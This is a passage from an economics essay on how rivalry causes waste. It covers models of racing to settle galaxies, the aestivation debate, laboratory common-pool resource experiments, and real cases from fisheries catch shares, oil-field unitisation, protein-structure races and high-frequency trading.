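Sandberg also considers two groups from the same civilisation who set out at the same time. If each can see the other's plans, the group with more resources gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places as the other group and use its extra mass to make its own probes faster.

The weaker group could concentrate on fewer targets. Suppose the stronger group has 60 units of mass and the weaker one has 40, and each wants to send one unit of probes to each of 30 stars. The stronger group's probes travel at 87 per cent of light speed and the weaker group's at 66 per cent. If the weaker group aims at only ten stars, its probes can travel at 97 per cent and arrive first. But if the stronger group anticipates this, it can use just over 40 units on those ten stars and get there first. It can use the rest to reach ten more stars at nearly its original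 speed, but it has to leave the last ten for later.

The weaker group therefore needs secrecy or surprise. Without either, it would drop out, like the firm two steps behind in a patent race, and the stronger group could then travel at whatever speed suited it.

A group can also win by starting late. If a probe at speed v₁ leaves now and a faster one at speed v₂ leaves after a delay d, the second arrives first at a distance L when

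L/v₁ > d + L/v₂.

Increasing a ship's speed from 80 to 81 per cent of light speed justifies a delay of about 15 million years for a destination a billion light-years away, but only a year and a half for a star 100 light-years away. Rivals who expect better engines may therefore put off launching to distant galaxies while hurrying to claim nearby stars.

Delaying launch can also help a group win a race, as in Sandberg's example of a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and spends them all on the trip, which takes 240 years at 83 per cent of light speed. The other group would take 361 years if it left directly. Instead, it first settles nearby stars, uses their resources to launch much faster probes, and arrives after 214 years. It would not win if it spent less than seven years or more than 40 gathering resources.

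The first group loses because it made the mistake of not gathering nearby resources, which it could also have done. The example also assumes that settlers can use new resources quickly. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that this takes about 40 years, a delay that would rule out gathering first over 200 light-years but would hardly matter over 200 million light-years. A settler without rivals would have the same reason to gather first and travel later, so doing this is not evidence of competition.

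Sandberg names two cases in which a settler might rationally use almost any amount of resources. The first is a route so dangerous that nearly every probe fails. If a probe meets k fatal obstacles on average, the settler has to launch about eᵏ probes for one to survive. That is about three probes when k is 1, 22,000 when k is 10, and nearly 500 million when k is 20. Most routes therefore need either few probes or too many to be feasible, and only a few in between would tempt a settler to use vast resources. A lone settler could often avoid the danger by going more slowly or in shorter hops.

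The second case arises only when there are rivals. Once both sides travel at the highest practical speed, neither can win by going faster, but each can still send more probes to improve its chance of arriving first.

### What share rivals might burn

The formula for dissipation in a contest shows how much those lottery tickets could matter. Suppose two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each burns some of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burn. With m = 1 and a prize of one galaxy, each side burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of its holdings. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, and a quarter of the original two galaxies has been burned.

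The loss shrinks quickly as m, which measures how much spending affects who wins, gets smaller. With m = 2, each side uses up everything it owns. With m = 0.1, each uses up 5 per cent of its holdings, and together they lose 2.5 per cent of the two galaxies. People who disagree about whether a race through space would be ruinous are therefore largely disagreeing about the value of m.

A low value seems more likely because, beyond a certain point, more energy barely changes the arrival time, and faster probes need heavier shields. A settler may also be unable to burn a star quickly. The Sun turns less than one part in ten trillion of its mass into light each year. If Hanson's settlers used all the starlight in a galaxy during a 600,000-year race, they would consume less than a ten-millionth of the stars' mass. His model allows a loss that small, although the phrase "burning the cosmic commons"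 suggests a far larger one.

But a small gain in speed can still decide a race. Over a billion light-years, a probe at 99.995 per cent of light speed arrives about five million years ahead of one at 99.5 per cent. If whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy, that lead is worth as much as a lead of a billion years. Diminishing returns therefore protect the resources only if something, such as heat from interstellar gas, sets a top speed that extra energy can't raise.

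Even with a limit on speed, settlers could use up resources in other ways. Rivals who arrive together might fight over each star, and the side with more ships might win. Sandberg assumes that this won't happen, because a defender could destroy a star's resources before an invader could use them, so attacking would leave the invader worse off. This assumption matters because if attackers had the advantage, settlers would have to put a lot of resources into weapons even after every star had been claimed.

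The contest over two galaxies also assumes that the two sides start out owning as much as they are fighting for. But settlers who launch from one solar system own only about one star in 10²², so even burning all of it would be a negligible loss to the universe. A race could destroy a large share of the universe only if settlers at each new star also burned its matter to reach the next.

How much a race would use up therefore depends heavily on how far a probe can travel in one flight. If a probe can cross most of the reachable universe, the frontier will have moved on long before anyone can harvest the galaxies in between, and colonists there will have nothing left to race for. If it can travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, each new colony will have fresh targets ahead of it and a whole galaxy's resources to spend on reaching them. Short flights would also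 provide the many generations required for the selection Hanson describes.

Resources at home would limit the race less if probes could collect fuel on the way. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that probes could scoop up thin gas between the stars and reproduce in flight. If these probes kept accelerating, they would throw much of what they collected backwards at high speed, making it hard for those behind them to use. Nobody has shown how much matter this could spoil.

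On present evidence, a race for speed alone would probably waste little, but a long series of contests over who holds each galaxy could waste a lot. Such contests are less well studied, and their outcome depends on unknowns such as whether defence is easier than attack in space. Bargaining could reduce the loss, and threats could increase it.

### Settling space without rivals

A lone settler still has a reason to travel fast, because the universe is expanding and a slow probe never catches up with most distant galaxies. A probe can reach roughly 0.12 billion galaxies if launched at 50 per cent of light speed, 0.76 billion at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent.

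Waiting loses much less, because only a little more than one galaxy a year moves out of reach. A delay of a million years loses about one in 4,000 of the galaxies reachable at the highest speed. Travelling at 99 per cent of light speed instead of 50 per cent brings about four billion more galaxies within reach. A patient settler who wants as many galaxies as possible should therefore take the time to develop the best engines it can, and then travel very fast.

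Refuelling can make up for some lack of speed. A probe that coasts through expanding space gradually slows down relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports calculations by Stuart Armstrong for a probe that starts at half the speed of light. With a single launch, it can reach galaxies now about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years and accelerates again, it can reach 7.5 billion light-years, which gives it access to more than six times the volume. Stopping extends the range by 60 per cent at 80 per cent of light speed, but makes little difference for the very fastest probes.

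Removing rivals would change when an agent's probes leave more than how fast they travel. Suppose one side launches probes today at 95 per cent of light speed, and the other waits a million years to launch at 99 per cent. The later probes overtake the earlier ones about 23.5 million light-years out. Everything nearer goes to the side that left first, including the rest of our own galaxy and Andromeda. This region is less than a hundred-millionth of the volume the faster probes can reach, but it contains all the resources that either side could use in the next few million years.

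The race to settle space could begin in the solar system. According to a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the essay holds that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, has a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The commenter thinks this is probably only 10 to 35 years away, so a delay that is negligible on the scale of galaxies could decide who gets to settle them, unless one power had already secured the solar system and was free to wait.

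Some goals would make even this power leave early. Olson points out that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually cut clusters of galaxies off from each other. That is acceptable to a civilisation that only wants happy people in each galaxy, but one that wants to combine the matter of many clusters, perhaps to build a brain a billion light-years across, has to gather it before then.

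### Rivals nobody has met

A power with no rivals on Earth might still have rivals elsewhere in space. Olson models civilisations that appear at random places and times, spread in all directions, and keep what they take. The same equations describe bubbles forming and growing in a boiling liquid. The civilisations eventually meet, and those that started early and spread fast have filled more of the space.

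Sandberg uses a similar model to ask where a civilisation should send its probes. Nearby galaxies will probably still be free whenever it reaches them, but there are few of them. Other civilisations will probably have claimed the very distant ones before it arrives. The best targets lie at about the typical distance between civilisations, because most of the resources still open to competition are there. If civilisations are so rare that the expansion of the universe separates them before they can meet, there is no race.

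Alien rivals seem to be a reason to travel fast but hardly a reason to leave sooner. If two civilisations 2 billion light-years apart expand towards each other at 98 per cent of light speed, they meet in the middle, ignoring the expansion of space. If one of them starts a million years late, the border moves about half a million light-years towards it. If it starts on time but travels at 99 per cent of light speed, the border moves about 5 million light-years the other way, so the extra percentage point of speed would make up for a delay of about ten million years.

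Such rivals also couldn't monitor each other closely enough to respond in time, because news of a change of plan could take a billion years to arrive. Each would have to choose its speed based on a guess about how common civilisations are.

Neither model shows how much the race would use up. In Olson's model, civilisations turn between 1 and 5 per cent of the universe's matter into radiation to power their own activities. The calculation does not include the energy for the journeys.

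### Saving energy for a colder universe

Settlers who have claimed their galaxies still have to decide when to use them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should store its energy and sleep for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens.

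The minimum energy for erasing a bit, Landauer's bound, is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled to its final temperature, some 10³⁰ times lower. The same energy will then be enough to erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits.

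If this is right, using resources early is by far the largest waste a race could cause. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the sleeping civilisation has solved its internal conflicts and can hold its territory against others. It must also be extremely patient, because on their figures the amount of computing possible per unit of energy grows by only about 5 per cent every billion years. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate and the risk of a rival seizing its stored energy add up to less than that. A one in ten chance of seizure every billion years would be enough to make the agent use the energy at once.

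Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could switch itself off while it waits, so that it would not experience the delay. This might solve the problem of impatience, but rivals could still raid its stored resources while it was switched off.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing, at least for now. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer and into something else. The original argument assumes that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, where the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature, but the universe has many other places to put it.

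Suppose two equal blocks of matter start at 400 and 100 degrees above absolute zero. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can drive a machine that erases bits and moves their disorder into the cold block. The machine stops when both blocks reach 250 degrees. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far apart the blocks' temperatures were at the start, and is the same whether the machine runs today or in a trillion years.

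Waiting starts to pay only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. All that remains then is the difference between its own lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. If the matter is at a temperature T₁ and the sky at T₂, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂).

This comes to 6.7 when the sky is ten times colder than the matter, and to 992 when it is a thousand times colder. An agent that uses the temperature difference when the sky is only ten times colder brings its matter down to the temperature of the sky. If it then uses each further drop as it comes, it gains practically nothing more, so it ends up with less than 1 per cent of what it could have had by waiting until the sky was a thousand times colder.

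Bennett and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could postpone even this by building containers, trapping some of the background radiation in them, and using that radiation as another place to put disorder. It could keep doing this for as long as it had matter to build with. It would therefore have a reason to take over otherwise useless matter, whether or not anyone else wanted it.

Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, but their main objection looks sound. *Space races* ends by warning that settlers who lose touch with each other could waste a factor of 10³⁰ by using their resources too soon. If the objection holds, they would lose little by using their galaxies early, as long as they put the resulting disorder into matter they control.

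## Laboratory experiments with people

In about an hour, an experimenter can compare how people harvest a simulated fish stock with and without rivals, whereas nobody can settle a galaxy twice to make the same comparison. The experimenter gives some participants the stock to themselves, makes others share it, and pays them all according to their results. Because the experimenter also writes the rules for how the stock grows, they can calculate how well a perfect player would have done.

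### Eight people sharing a pool

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker describe the best-known experiments of this kind in *Rules, Games, and Common-Pool Resources* (1994). Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared one, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. If the group put in X tokens, each earned 23 − 0.25X cents.

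The group earns most if it puts in 36 tokens in total, which then pay 14 cents each. Each added token lowers the return on all the tokens, but the person who adds it bears only part of that loss. Eight selfish players would therefore put in 64 tokens, which pay 7 cents each, and would get only about 40 per cent of the extra money they could have earned from the shared investment.

When each person had 25 tokens per round, real groups did even worse, getting 21 per cent. One chance to talk raised this to 55 per cent, and regular discussions raised it to 73 per cent, although nobody could enforce a promise. Participants who could pay to fine each other, but couldn't talk, got 37 per cent before the cost of the fines and only 9 per cent after it. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines got 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after costs. So people who can make agreements can avoid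 most of the waste without removing any rivals.

However, the shared investment reset every round, so overusing it in one round did not reduce what the group could earn later. These experiments therefore measure the losses from crowding but provide little evidence about haste.

### Taking the other users away

*Sustainability as a dynamic game* (Buechel, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether rivals cause the waste. The 282 participants were recruited online. In one version of the game, four people each start with 100 points and decide every round how many to keep and how many to put back. If the group puts back at least half, everyone's allowance stays the same in the next round. If it puts back less, the allowance shrinks and never recovers. For example, a group that puts back 40 per cent in the first round has allowances of 80 in the second.

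In another version, one person plays alone under the same rule. Both versions have a 35 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the players face the same risk and differ only in whether they have rivals.

The best plan in both versions is to put back half. A lone player who does this can expect about 143 points in total, compared with 100 for keeping everything in the first round. In a group, selfish players put back nothing. If the other three each put back 50 points, a player who keeps an extra 50 loses only about 23 points later, because the allowance falls by a quarter. A lone player who did the same would lose 93.

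| | Four users | One user | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to put back almost exactly half | 24% | 48% | 100% |
| Rounds in which enough was put back | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| Games with the full allowance after five rounds | 11% | 34% | 100% |
| Average allowance after five rounds | 47 | 65 | 100 |

The allowance fell by 53 points with four players and by 35 points with one, so removing the other players prevented about a third of the loss. Groups did better than selfish players would have, since only about 12 per cent of their decisions were to put back nothing or almost nothing. But the allowance was smaller at the end of two thirds of the single-player games, even though nobody else could affect it.

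Lone players put back 48 per cent on average, close to the correct 50 per cent. Their problem was that putting back too little shrinks the allowance, and putting back extra later does not restore it. Someone who puts back 40 per cent in one round and 60 per cent in the next averages 50 per cent but still loses a fifth of the allowance.

Some lone players may have been cautious rather than mistaken. A player who follows the best plan gets only 50 points if the game ends after the first round, while a player who keeps everything is certain to get 100. Only about 3 per cent of lone players' decisions came close to keeping everything, but milder caution could explain part of the shortfall.

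Buechel and colleagues also tried a version with four users who had to put back only a quarter. Their average allowance after five rounds was 74, higher than the lone players' 65, although only 22 per cent of groups kept the full allowance. By average allowance, a more forgiving resource helped more than removing the rivals did. However, *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* found that fast regrowth was necessary but not sufficient for groups to manage a shared stock well.

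### Owners who misjudge regrowth

Experience in the industry doesn't seem to prevent such losses. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to each manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Although each person had exclusive rights to their stock, they built fleets that were 60 per cent too large on average, and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Moxnes thinks this happened because they misjudged how the stock responds to fishing.

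The model in Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, shows how easily this can happen. A lake holds at most 1,000 units of fish. If the owner leaves z units after a harvest, the stock grows before the next one by

1.5·z·(1 − z/1000).

The fish stock grows most, by 375 units, when the owner leaves 500 units in the lake. A full lake has no room for more fish, and a nearly empty one has too few to breed.

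Suppose the owner takes 400 units every time, which is only 7 per cent more than the lake can supply indefinitely. Because the lake starts full, harvesting makes the fish population grow faster at first. Growth rises from 360 units after the first harvest to 375 after the fourth, and is still 372 after the sixth. The owner gets twelve full harvests, then finds only 76 units left for the thirteenth. Someone who judged the policy by its early results would have thought it was working.

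In the experiment, 121 people each had a lake to themselves and made 100 decisions about how much to harvest. Hey and colleagues paid them in proportion to their total catch. The best plan is to take 500 units first, then 375 each time, and everything left at the end, which yields 38,125 units. Some participants had a calculator that showed how the stock would grow. Some saw the exact size of the stock, while others saw an estimate that could be up to 25 per cent too high or too low.

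| What the owner knew | People | Average catch, as a share of the maximum | Catch from a careful method | People who mostly left too many fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and exact stock | 25 | 87% | 100% | 60% |
| Growth and estimated stock | 35 | 73% | 99.7% | 49% |
| Exact stock only | 31 | 66% | 98.6% | 65% |
| Estimated stock only | 30 | 40% | 85.4% | 90% |

Hey and colleagues simulated the careful method using only the information that participants had, so the gap between its catch and the participants' catch comes mostly from how people used that information. Three participants who had only an estimate of the stock wiped out the stock within 19 harvests because the estimate was too high and they trusted it.

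Most of the errors in the worst-informed group were in the opposite direction. Half of its members caught almost nothing, so the lake stayed nearly full and the stock hardly grew. Hey and colleagues suggest that these members thought a larger stock always grows faster. They wasted the resource by fishing too slowly, and removing rivals could not have helped because they had none.

Lone owners seem to take too much or too little depending on the task. Moxnes's participants had to invest in ships, while Hey's only chose a catch. The starting point may matter too. In Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, participants set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen. All of them allowed too many reindeer, apparently because they thought of the pasture as fixed.

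Many people also failed to settle on a steady policy. In Hey's experiment, 45 per cent alternated between heavy fishing and letting the stock recover, although steady harvests would have yielded more. Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun (2019) found in *Sustainable management of renewable resources* that lone users brought a simulated resource to a stable level only 56 per cent of the time.

### Short-sighted users and selfish ones

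A user may drain a resource because they don't care about the future, or because they expect someone else to take whatever is left. In *Individual and strategic behaviors in a dynamic extraction problem*, Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues (2022) had the same people use simulated groundwater alone and then in pairs to tell these reasons apart. Pumping costs less when the water level is high, so a user who saves water now pays less to pump later.

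An earlier version of the study, *On the modeling and testing of groundwater resource models* (2019), gives the settings. The water starts at a level of 15 and refills at a constant rate. From its equations, one can work out where the level would settle with different kinds of user:

| | Users who plan ahead | Users who ignore the future |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 20 | 5.1 |
| Two selfish users | 6.6 | almost 0 |
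| Two users who cooperate | 20 | – |

Giving a far-sighted user an equally far-sighted rival therefore lowers the water level almost as much as making a lone user ignore the future entirely. The fish war had a similar result.

The 70 students in the 2019 version could change their pumping rate at any moment during a five-minute game. In the published results, the researchers classified about a quarter of the lone players and about a quarter of the pairs as optimal because they followed the best path closely enough. No player or pair behaved as if they ignored the future. A pair was more likely to cooperate if at least one member had played optimally alone.

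Everyone played alone first, for fifteen minutes including practice, so they had more experience when they played in pairs. That experience may have made up for some of the harm from sharing, so the two equal shares don't show that rivals made no difference.

The absence of short-sighted players may not be typical either. Djiguemde and colleagues mention an earlier groundwater experiment by Herr and co-authors in which people acted more short-sightedly when pumping raised future costs than when it raised only current ones.

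Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, found that people rarely use threats to keep each other from overusing a stock, even when they have a lot to gain. The most common behaviour was to respond only to the current stock, not to the other person's earlier choices, though this became less common as the gains from cooperation grew. Threats seem to prevent overuse less effectively than the conversations in Ostrom's experiments.

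People may be able to share a resource reasonably well with a simple strategy. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs drew on a stock that grew in real time. Some used a rule of thumb, such as taking little until the stock had recovered and then taking a constant amount. Their stocks ended up about as high as in the best outcome that selfish players could sustain in theory. Pairs were less likely to deplete the resource if it started in good condition.

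### Races in the laboratory

Experiments on patent races have mostly varied how many rivals a contestant has or how close they are. In *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (1988), Isaac and Reynolds found that with more contestants, each invested less but their combined investment rose. Loury's model, in which firms pay for research at the start, predicts both effects. However, comparing larger groups with smaller ones omits the step from two contestants to one, which saves the most in the models.

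The gap between contestants also matters. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races that went on indefinitely and offered several prizes. People invested most when their rivals were close. In most versions, one contestant eventually got well ahead, and total investment fell. A leader can therefore slow down while its rivals are still in the race, as the theory suggests. But slight rule changes affected people's behaviour much less than the theory predicted. Zizzo's earlier experiment, *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), also found only limited support for a model in which effort depends on the gap.

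### Impatience and small stakes

Laboratory experiments separate rivalry from error much better than they measure impatience. Participants usually get their money at the end of the session, so taking a point in the first round doesn't get them paid any sooner than taking it in the last. If a lone participant takes too much too early, impatience for money is unlikely to be the reason.

Experimenters can imitate impatience by making later gains worth less, or by adding a chance that the game will end, but people may not respond as an impatient person would. In *Discounting and extraction behavior in continuous time resource experiments*, Davin and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of applying the same discount rate. One expressed gains by their value at the start of the game, and the other by their value at the current moment. A rational player should act the same under both, but the change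 affected how much of the resource people extracted. An experiment that tries to vary impatience may therefore partly measure how well people understand the payments.

The stakes are also small. Participants in Buechel's experiment earned an average of £7.80 for about an hour. In Hey's, owners with full information earned about €13 on average, when perfect play would have paid €15. Some may not have thought the last €2 was worth the effort. A real fishery owner would have far more to lose and could hire a biologist for advice.

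An AI agent might avoid many of these mistakes. A capable agent that knew the growth rule in Hey's model could quickly calculate the best harvest. Without that rule, it would have to learn by trying different harvests. Hey and colleagues simulated a careful method that did not require knowing the growth rule or the exact stock, and it lost about 15 per cent of the possible catch on average. Even a patient agent with no rivals and perfect arithmetic would waste some of the catch while it learned how the resource grows.

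## Industries in which rivalry was reduced

In a few industries, new rules or different rewards have weakened the rivalry between fishing crews, oil companies or research groups, so economists can compare how they work under stronger and weaker rivalry. The stakes are far higher than in laboratory experiments, but the cases weren't chosen at random, so other differences can distort the comparisons.

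### Dividing the catch

Many governments limit a fleet's total catch each season and close the fishery when the boats reach the limit. This protects the fish but gives every crew a reason to hurry. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and each lands 10 tonnes a week. The season lasts ten weeks and each boat gets 100 tonnes. If one owner buys equipment that doubles the boat's weekly catch, the season shrinks to about nine weeks. That boat lands 182 tonnes and each of the others lands 91. If all ten owners buy the equipment, the season lasts five weeks and each boat is back to 100 tonnes, but every owner has paid for the equipment.

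Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe other harms in *Slowing the race to fish*. Boats that land their fish all at once flood the market, so processors freeze or can fish that would have sold for more fresh. Crews also take more risks in an already dangerous job.

Catch shares divide the catch limit in advance among boats, communities or cooperatives. A boat with a right to 100 tonnes can catch them in May or in October, and a bigger engine won't increase its share. All ten boats may still be fishing, but one boat's catch no longer reduces what the others are allowed to take.

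Season length is a good measure of haste here, because the limit fixes how much the fleet can catch. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith matched 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that didn't, and compared the two groups before and after the change. On average, catch shares lengthened the season. In *Sharing the catch means more for everyone*, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) cites a study by Grimm and co-authors in which the average season grew from 63 to 245 days, and revenue was 27 per cent higher after one year and 68 per cent higher after ten. EDF campaigns for catch shares, so it has a reason to choose favourable figures.

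The season became shorter in a few of the 39 fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species in places where boats catch several kinds of fish. A crew with guaranteed shares of several species can choose when to fish for each, and may find it convenient to catch the cheap ones all at once. A short season therefore does not always mean that crews are racing each other.

It is harder to tell whether catch shares also protect the fish. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) studied catches from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10 per cent of its earlier maximum. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. Fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

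Governments may have introduced catch shares mainly where fish were already doing well. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared fisheries in the same ecosystem or with related species. The risk of collapse was still about 7 percentage points lower with catch shares, and it fell by about another half a point for each year they had been in place. That yearly fall roughly offset the yearly rise in collapses elsewhere. It is also the better evidence, because a fishery that was only healthier to begin with would have no obvious reason to keep improving relative to the others.

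Lawson and Smith (2023) point out in *A synthetic control approach* that selection can also make catch limits look less effective than they are, because governments tend to set them for stocks that are already depleted.

A bigger problem is that catch shares come with a limit on the total catch, which many of the world's other fisheries probably lacked or didn't enforce. Costello's comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ending the race from the effect of the limit. There is also evidence that catch shares mostly make catches steadier from year to year, with little effect on the average catch. Overall, there is stronger evidence that catch shares slow the race than that they protect fish stocks.

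Critics also ask who receives the shares. If a government gives them to existing boat owners, newcomers have to buy shares to enter the fishery. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the savings come from consolidation, which can enrich the remaining owners without helping the rest of a fishing town. Ending a race can raise a fishery's total value while leaving some people worse off.

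### One operator for an oil field

Competition to extract oil can reduce the total amount recovered. In the United States, the rule of capture gives oil to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from under a neighbour's land. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explain how this leads companies to drill too many wells and pump too fast. The underground pressure drops, and gas dissolved in the oil bubbles out. The oil then flows less easily, and much of it stays in the rock permanently. In the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1952.

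Under unitisation, the owners of an oil field let one company run the whole field and divide the revenue by a formula. A trade journal estimated in 1957 that fully unitised fields would recover 44 per cent of their oil, compared with 39 per cent for partly unitised ones. Estimates from the 1940s suggested that in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil to the surface, early unitisation would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping. These figures are engineers' estimates and do not come from comparisons of matched fields.

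The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas failed to agree on a single operator and instead divided the field into 28 areas. They then drilled 427 wells along the boundaries and injected water to stop oil from moving between areas. These wells cost about $156 million and were not needed to produce oil.

Owners often took years to agree, or never did, even though they had so much to gain. The main obstacle was dividing the revenue. The owners had to fix their shares permanently, because once a single operator moved the wells, nobody could tell whose land the oil came from. But each company knew most about its own land, and its rivals had little reason to trust its figures. In the Prentice field, estimates of how much space the rock had for oil differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

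Small owners had the most to gain from holding out. Suppose a field is worth $100 million if its owners unite now and $90 million if they wait a year. The others offer one small owner 5 per cent, but that owner believes another year of production will prove its land deserves 8 per cent. It waits because it expects $7.2 million later instead of $5 million now, and the delay costs the field $10 million. A company with 40 per cent of the land, spread across the field, would lose $4 million from the delay, so it wants a quick deal.

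The rules for reaching agreement made a large difference:

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When owners usually negotiated | before drilling | after developing the field | after developing the field |
| Agreement needed | a majority | 63 per cent, by area | everyone |
| Share of oil from fully unitised fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Share of oil from fully unitised fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

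Most of Wyoming's oil land belongs to the federal government, which encouraged companies to unite before anyone knew where the oil was. The companies could then divide the revenue by area, because nobody knew who would gain from a different formula. Libecap and Wiggins found that talks over older federal fields, which companies had drilled before trying to unite, broke down as they did in Texas. This suggests that timing mattered more than any other feature of Wyoming. Texas could have changed its law, but the small companies that resisted private agreements also opposed laws that would have forced them to join.

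Unitisation, which puts one company in charge of a shared oil field, doesn't necessarily give the owners the same goal. Libecap and Smith (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, describe conflict and waste at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska after unitisation. Some companies owned more of the oil and others more of the gas, so they disagreed about which to favour. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that contracts can't cover every such dispute, so unitisation may sometimes be worse than competition.

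### Publishing first

Scientists who study the shapes of proteins also compete to publish first. They grow crystals of a protein, measure how X-rays scatter from them and build a model of its structure. Taking more time generally gives a better model but increases the risk that another team will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose these races get 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. The loser therefore keeps much of the reward, unlike the loser of a patent race.

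In a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined 20,434 protein structures in a public database that records standard measures of their quality. They used facts known before the work began, such as whether the protein was human, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Promising structures, those with high predicted citations, were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 1.8 years, but the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

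Promising proteins might be harder to model, so Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These publicly funded teams try to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They have less reason to race to be first, and they spent slightly longer on promising structures than on others. The quality of their work also declined as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than that of other teams. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, the difference between them implies that competition made scientists finish the most promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

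However, the structural-genomics groups were faster overall, averaging 0.6 years from collecting their data to releasing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. Their mission was to release results quickly, and they rarely stopped to write a paper first. Their proteins were also somewhat simpler. The teams with less rivalry thus worked faster because of their mission, and they didn't sacrifice quality.

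Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish an imaginary project, telling them at random that a rival was likely or unlikely. Those told that a rival was unlikely said 17 months on average, compared with 11 months for those told that one was likely. The group expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on that measure. Skipping checks can explain only a little of the six-month difference, so these scientists may have expected to work harder or put other projects aside. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers, but respondents might behave differently in a real race.

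A rushed result is most wasteful when nobody can build on it. In an example from the study, a careful team needs a year to produce a good structure. If a hurried team produces a poor one in six months, a second team then spends a year starting again with new crystals, so the two teams take 18 months to do 12 months of work. A rushed survey of bird eggs that covers only half the species wastes little, because someone else can add the other half.

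Later teams restored about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide partly because it is hard to know why a team repeated a structure. Some might have done so anyway, for instance because their equipment had improved.

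### Trading first

Being first to trade a share may benefit hardly anyone else, unlike being first to publish a protein's structure, which at least gives other scientists something to use. Suppose a seller offers a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. Several trading firms see the news at almost the same moment and try to buy at the old price, while the seller tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the 2 pence goes to whoever's message arrives first.

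Records of completed trades don't show who lost these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore used nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It found that the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about a fifth of trading in these shares.

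Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That figure is the money firms compete for. It excludes what they spend on the race, including the cost of microwave links between cities and computers next to the exchange. Judging by economic models of contests, that spending could be anything from a small part of the prize to nearly all of it. Other investors also pay, because sellers who expect to lose such races protect themselves by offering worse prices.

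Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, so concentration had not slowed the industry down. In models of patent races, a few rivals can also be enough to cause most of the waste.

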